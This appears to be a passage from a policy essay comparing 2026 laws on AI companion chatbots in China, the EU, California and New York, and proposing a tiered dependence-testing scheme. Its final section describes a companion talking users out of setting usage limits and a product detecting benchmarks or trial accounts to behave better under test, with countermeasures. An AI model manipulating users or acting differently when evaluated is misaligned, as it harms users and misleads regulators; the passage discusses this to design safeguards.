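A threshold that suits one purpose may be useless for another. A companion with 100,000 users deserves more scrutiny than one with 100, but its size is not evidence that it causes compulsive use. Two hours of conversation may be a reasonable point for a reminder, but it would be a poor test of whether someone has lost control. Most of the numbers in the new laws on companions trigger requirements or limit use, and hardly any are scores that a companion must reach to pass a test.

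### China's measures

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) describes them as one of the first comprehensive national policies on companion chatbots. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are not covered unless they also do this.

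#### What companies may not do

Article 8 contains the ban on inducing dependence. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa, translates the offense as pandering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. All three are in one clause, so regulators may have to prove all of them. Article 10 also forbids companies to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of their services. Proving a company's goals would probably require internal documents.

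Article 19 is close to the goodbye rule that De Freitas and colleagues' experiments support. When a user asks to leave, whether by voice, by keyword or by closing a window, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. Companies must also give notice before closing a service, though the article on closures sets no minimum notice period.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Companies have to identify underage users and switch them to a "minor mode" with optional time limits. They also have to let parents block characters and restrict spending.

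#### Who gets the two-hour reminder

Article 18 of China's rules for AI companions, in City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. This requirement has no condition about dependence, so it covers all users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the reminder among the duties toward users who show signs of excessive dependence. Article 18 covers those users in a separate sentence, which requires a prominent notice to them that an AI wrote the replies.

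This version is also easier to apply because it needs only a clock. But the article doesn't define continuous use. A person who exchanges messages in ten-minute bursts all day could spend five hours with a companion and never see the reminder. Vasiliu's patient, who spent about two hours a day in total with five virtual lovers, would probably not have seen it either.

#### Assessment and fines

A company must assess its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service or adds related functions, when new technology significantly changes the service, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provincial regulator reviews the reports every year. App stores must check that the company has completed the assessment for its companion, and may have to refuse or remove the companion if the company has not.

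The assessment has to cover user numbers, time spent, ages, complaints, training data and how the company handles emergencies. It doesn't have to include a measure of dependence, even though companies are expected to act under Article 18 when they find signs of it. They have no guidance on which signs to look for.

China's draft measures told companies to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, as long as they protected privacy (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). The final measures require companies to identify safety risks to users but drop that explicit instruction. A technical standard may still provide a method for assessing dependence. After China regulated generative AI in 2023, a standards committee took several months to publish the tests for training data and model outputs. The same committee has called for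 submissions for a standard on human-like AI.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) recommend changing the measures to include risk testing in advance and clearer definitions. They also want the rules to consider people's mental condition when identifying vulnerable users. Considering mental condition would fit the evidence better than using age alone, since anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence among Chinese adolescents. But a company would have to collect or infer sensitive health information about its customers, and might use it to sell them more.

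Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) when a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. They rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (up to about $30,000) when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. These sums are tiny for a large company, and a proper dependence trial would cost far more. Regulators can also order the service to stop, which is a stronger threat than the fines.

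### The EU's proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the act mainly as protection for minors on social networks and video platforms, but Article 14 deals with chatbots. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said when announcing the proposal that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

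Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the article applies to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Companies would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, monitor them afterward. Chatbots built into social networks or games would not be allowed to switch themselves on or appear prominently on the screen.

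The word "likely" could mean that a feature makes most users dependent, or that it makes dependence measurably more common. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, roughly 25% of people with a warm AI had the dependency profile, compared with 21% of those with a cool one. The warm AI would pass easily under the first reading but might fail under the second. A better measure of dependence and a trial of teenagers would not resolve this ambiguity. Roeingh describes the boundary between attachment and dependency as unclear and mentions no method for locating it.

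The proposal is much more specific about memory. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. The rationale is that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child, because a chatbot that forgets the suicidal thoughts a child described last night may misread today's messages. The safety exception covers that case in principle, but a company has to retain the information to know that it matters.

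There is also little evidence that memory causes attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made no difference to how much participants liked the AI. Privacy is still a good reason for the limit on memory.

Exempting small enterprises from monitoring looks like a mistake. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A company of 40 people can run an app with millions of users, and small companies may also have the fewest staff working on safety. An exemption based on the number of users would make more sense.

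### California and New York

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to remind users they know are minors to take a break after three hours of continuous use. The reminders must be on by default and must repeat that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Singer and Sheehan contrast this reliance on lawsuits with China's central supervision and note that nobody has tested either approach at scale.

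An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and other encouragement to use the product more. Legislators dropped that clause before the bill passed. Leaving out the rule on unpredictable rewards was defensible, because it was the part based most directly on research on slot machines, and the comparison with slot machines remains untested. But legislators also removed the broader requirement to prevent companies' products from encouraging more use.

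SB 243's one rule about measurement requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law has no similar rule for dependence, although the same wording could easily have been extended to cover it.

California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to publish yearly child-safety risk assessments and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the legislative package also limits chatbot sessions. The audits could become the first regular outside checks on dependence on American AI companions if auditors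 ask for data on dependence as well as a company's written policies.

New York already required AI companions to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. A new law, signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and bans 12 categories of "unsafe" features for minors, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. In the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), these features include claims to feel emotions, suggestions of a personal relationship, personal opinions, flattery, unsolicited questions about feelings and encouragement to keep secrets. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list and can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

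A company can offer these features only after an age check has established that the user is an adult, and a user's own statement of being over 18 isn't enough. The law therefore affects more than known minors, although news reports may suggest otherwise. Under the memory limit, a chatbot may not use personal information that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in any previous session. Because a new session can begin after five minutes, the chatbot may have to stop using that information well before the 12 hours are up.

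New York's approach doesn't require proof of dependence, so a tester only has to read the replies. But the law also bans behavior that doesn't lead to compulsive use. For example, "I think that's a lovely idea" could count as both flattery and a personal opinion. In Huang and colleagues' tests against a partly similar list, even the best model failed 13.8% of the checks, so strict enforcement would find every company in violation.

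| Rule | What a company must measure or check | Method for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures | User numbers, time spent, ages, safety risks, signs of dependence | None named |
| EU proposal, Article 14 | Risks before and after release, including emotional dependence | None in Roeingh's account |
| California's SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts, referrals to crisis services | None named |
| New York's 2026 law | Whether the user is a minor | None; it bans listed features |

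### Whether time limits work

Several of these rules assume that reminders or time limits reduce excessive use. China has the longest experience with limits, which it has applied to video games. In 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play at night. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts, from before and after the change. They found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. After the change, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be used heavily in a given week, an increase the researchers had decided in advance to treat as too small to matter.

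This result is weaker evidence against limits than it sounds, because the data did not distinguish minors from adults. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule halved heavy play among them, the total would fall by only 10%, and a general rise in gaming could easily hide that. Children could also have played on a parent's account. Still, if the rule had greatly changed young players' habits, a dataset this large would probably show some sign of it.

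There is better evidence for limits that people choose for themselves, which reduced adults' social media use in a trial by Allcott and colleagues. That result may not apply to teenagers when a government sets the limit.

I found no trial of two-hour or three-hour reminders for companion users. A company could easily run one by randomly assigning users to get a reminder after one, two or three hours, or no reminder, and comparing how many in each group exceed the limits they set for themselves. Until a trial shows that reminders work, they are only an inexpensive precaution.

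### An illustrative tiered scheme

A regulator could combine the drug model's testing with a few conduct rules. The numbers below illustrate how the parts would fit together, but no evidence yet shows that these numbers are the right ones.

Some rules would apply to every companion, regardless of test results. Companies would have to give notice before a shutdown, let people leave, and keep minors away from romantic characters. Because the trials would exclude minors, the scheme would protect them by restricting features, as China and New York do.

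A company would have to screen its product once 100,000 people a month use it for companionship, whatever the company calls it. Screening would consist of running benchmarks on the model's replies and surveying users. Once 1 million people a month use the product for companionship, the company would have to pay for outside researchers to run a full trial like the 20-week one described earlier. The regulator could order a trial of a smaller product if it received credible reports of harm.

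The pass mark would limit how far the share of companion users who repeatedly lose control of their use can exceed the share among users of a plain assistant. The table assumes that 5% of the assistant's users repeatedly lose control, that each group has 1,190 people, and that the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The range extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured increase.

| Share losing control of the companion | Increase | Plausible range | Class |
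|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2 points | 0.4 to 3.6 | Standard |
| 9% | 4 points | 2.3 to 5.7 | Provisional |
| 13% | 8 points | 6.1 to 9.9 | Restricted |

The first product is in the standard class because its whole range is below the margin. The second is provisional because the trial results don't show whether it exceeds the margin. It could stay on sale with notifications off by default and an invitation to set a weekly limit, and the company would repeat the trial with more people within a year. The third product clearly exceeds the margin. Its company would have to change the design and test it again before accepting new users, unless the trial also showed a substantial benefit. Existing users would keep their companion during the changes, since losing it suddenly can also cause harm.

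Under a fixed margin, the number of people a product is allowed to harm grows with its number of users. An increase of 4.3 percentage points means 4,300 more people who lose control among 100,000 users, but 430,000 among 10 million. Under drug law, regulators consider the scope of abuse as well as a drug's potential for it, and this scheme could include scope by setting a smaller margin for products with more users. If the true increase were zero, ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 5,900 people per group, and a company with 10 million users could afford a trial of that size.

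After release, outside researchers would follow a random sample of consenting users for four weeks each quarter, comparing their plans with their logs. They would need about 6,400 people each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, which would lead to a new trial. They could get the data through a requirement like one in a US bill. According to the Office of Rep. Balint's *Addictive Design Act Section by Section*, chatbot companies would have to give relevant data to approved researchers or face penalties of up to $10 million. The bill concerns young people's mental health, but the same requirement would work for adults.

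### Objections to the scheme

#### Benefits to lonely users

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, describe reported benefits for loneliness and mental health, as well as suicides and other serious harms allegedly linked to companions. A rule that made companions scarcer or duller could leave isolated people with nobody to talk to, and this harm would be much less visible than the harms that lead to lawsuits. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, makes a similar case about young people who use chatbots for legitimate purposes.

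The scheme tries to measure this benefit. If people with the companion end the trial less lonely than people on the waiting list, the company can use the result to keep even a restricted product open to new adult users, with a warning and the provisional class's protections. Accepted medical use plays the same role for oxycodone. But the people who benefit may not be the ones who lose control, and no formula can determine how much comfort for one group justifies a given amount of compulsion in another. Drug regulators make that judgment case by case, and companion regulators would have to do the same.

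Testing could also drive out small companies that serve lonely people well. If the trial's 5,000 participants each spent an hour a week on surveys for 20 weeks at £12 an hour, their pay alone would cost £1.2 million. That is £12 per user for an app with 100,000 users but £1.20 for one with a million, which is why the trigger is higher.

#### Adults' freedom to choose

Even with the restricted product in the table, 87% of users did not meet the definition of losing control. Forcing a redesign to protect the other 13% would take away something the 87% like. The scheme never penalizes a companion for being popular, since people who want no limit don't count toward the result, and it never locks an adult out because of a questionnaire score. But neither feature helps a contented user whose companion changes.

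It would be better to let adults turn the original design back on after waiting a week. The wait would be a minor inconvenience for a contented user, and someone who had been trying to cut down would have time to reconsider. Allowing the switch would weaken the protection, because some people who lose control would wait out the week and switch back. That seems acceptable in a country that lets adults drink and gamble.

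Age checks may be the greater burden on adults. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts age verification among the ineffective approaches lawmakers have carried over from social media, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. New York's law eases the burden by requiring at least one method that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, but adults will still have to prove their age before a chatbot may tell them its opinion. The tiered scheme needs such checks only for features it denies to minors, so a narrow list of those features would limit the burden.

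#### General chatbots outside the definition

A legal definition of an AI companion can be too narrow or too broad. China's definition excludes a work assistant until it begins to provide continuing emotional interaction, which is hard to define. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing has proposed three signs of such interaction: the system recognizes emotions, the emotions it recognizes affect its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. Singer and Sheehan report that two of the three would be enough. Many general chatbots would meet that test whenever a user was upset.

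New York's definition includes nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft would cover homework tutors, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The final law exempts customer service, technical and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else, so it still covers general assistants.

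Counting users avoids some of this, because the scheme then depends on what people do with a product. It uses a number of users rather than a percentage because even a tiny share of a huge product's users is a lot of people. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. They would be enough to require a trial even without its other companionship users.

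Companies could get the count without scanning private conversations by asking a random sample of 2,000 users whether they had used the chatbot for company that month. If 1% of a chatbot's 50 million users had done so, the survey would estimate about 500,000 people, give or take 220,000. This range is narrow enough to show that the product needs screening but is still below the level for a full trial. Some people would be too embarrassed to answer truthfully, so outside researchers should run the survey anonymously.

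#### Companies designing to the test

Any pass mark gives companies a reason to improve the score without improving the product. Keeping test conversations secret makes this harder for benchmarks. The trial, however, counts people who exceed their own limits, so a company could reduce the number of recorded failures by having its companion persuade users not to set any, for example by saying "let's not put a limit on us." This would make the problem worse.

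The outside researchers should therefore collect people's plans in a separate survey that the companion can't see or discuss. They should also compare the percentage of people in each group who choose no limit. If 60% of companion users and 30% of assistant users choose no limit, clinicians should interview some of those companion users before anyone accepts the result. Many of them may simply enjoy the companion, but some may have given up trying to control their use.

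A company could also make its product behave better during tests than in ordinary use. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A companion could likewise detect a benchmark, and a company that knew which accounts were in a trial could give them a gentler version. To guard against this, researchers can recruit some participants without the company's knowledge, have them use ordinary accounts, and compare their results with those of the other participants and later with the quarterly samples of ordinary users. A product that does well in its official trial but has twice as many users breaking their limits six months later should lose its class until the company can explain the difference.
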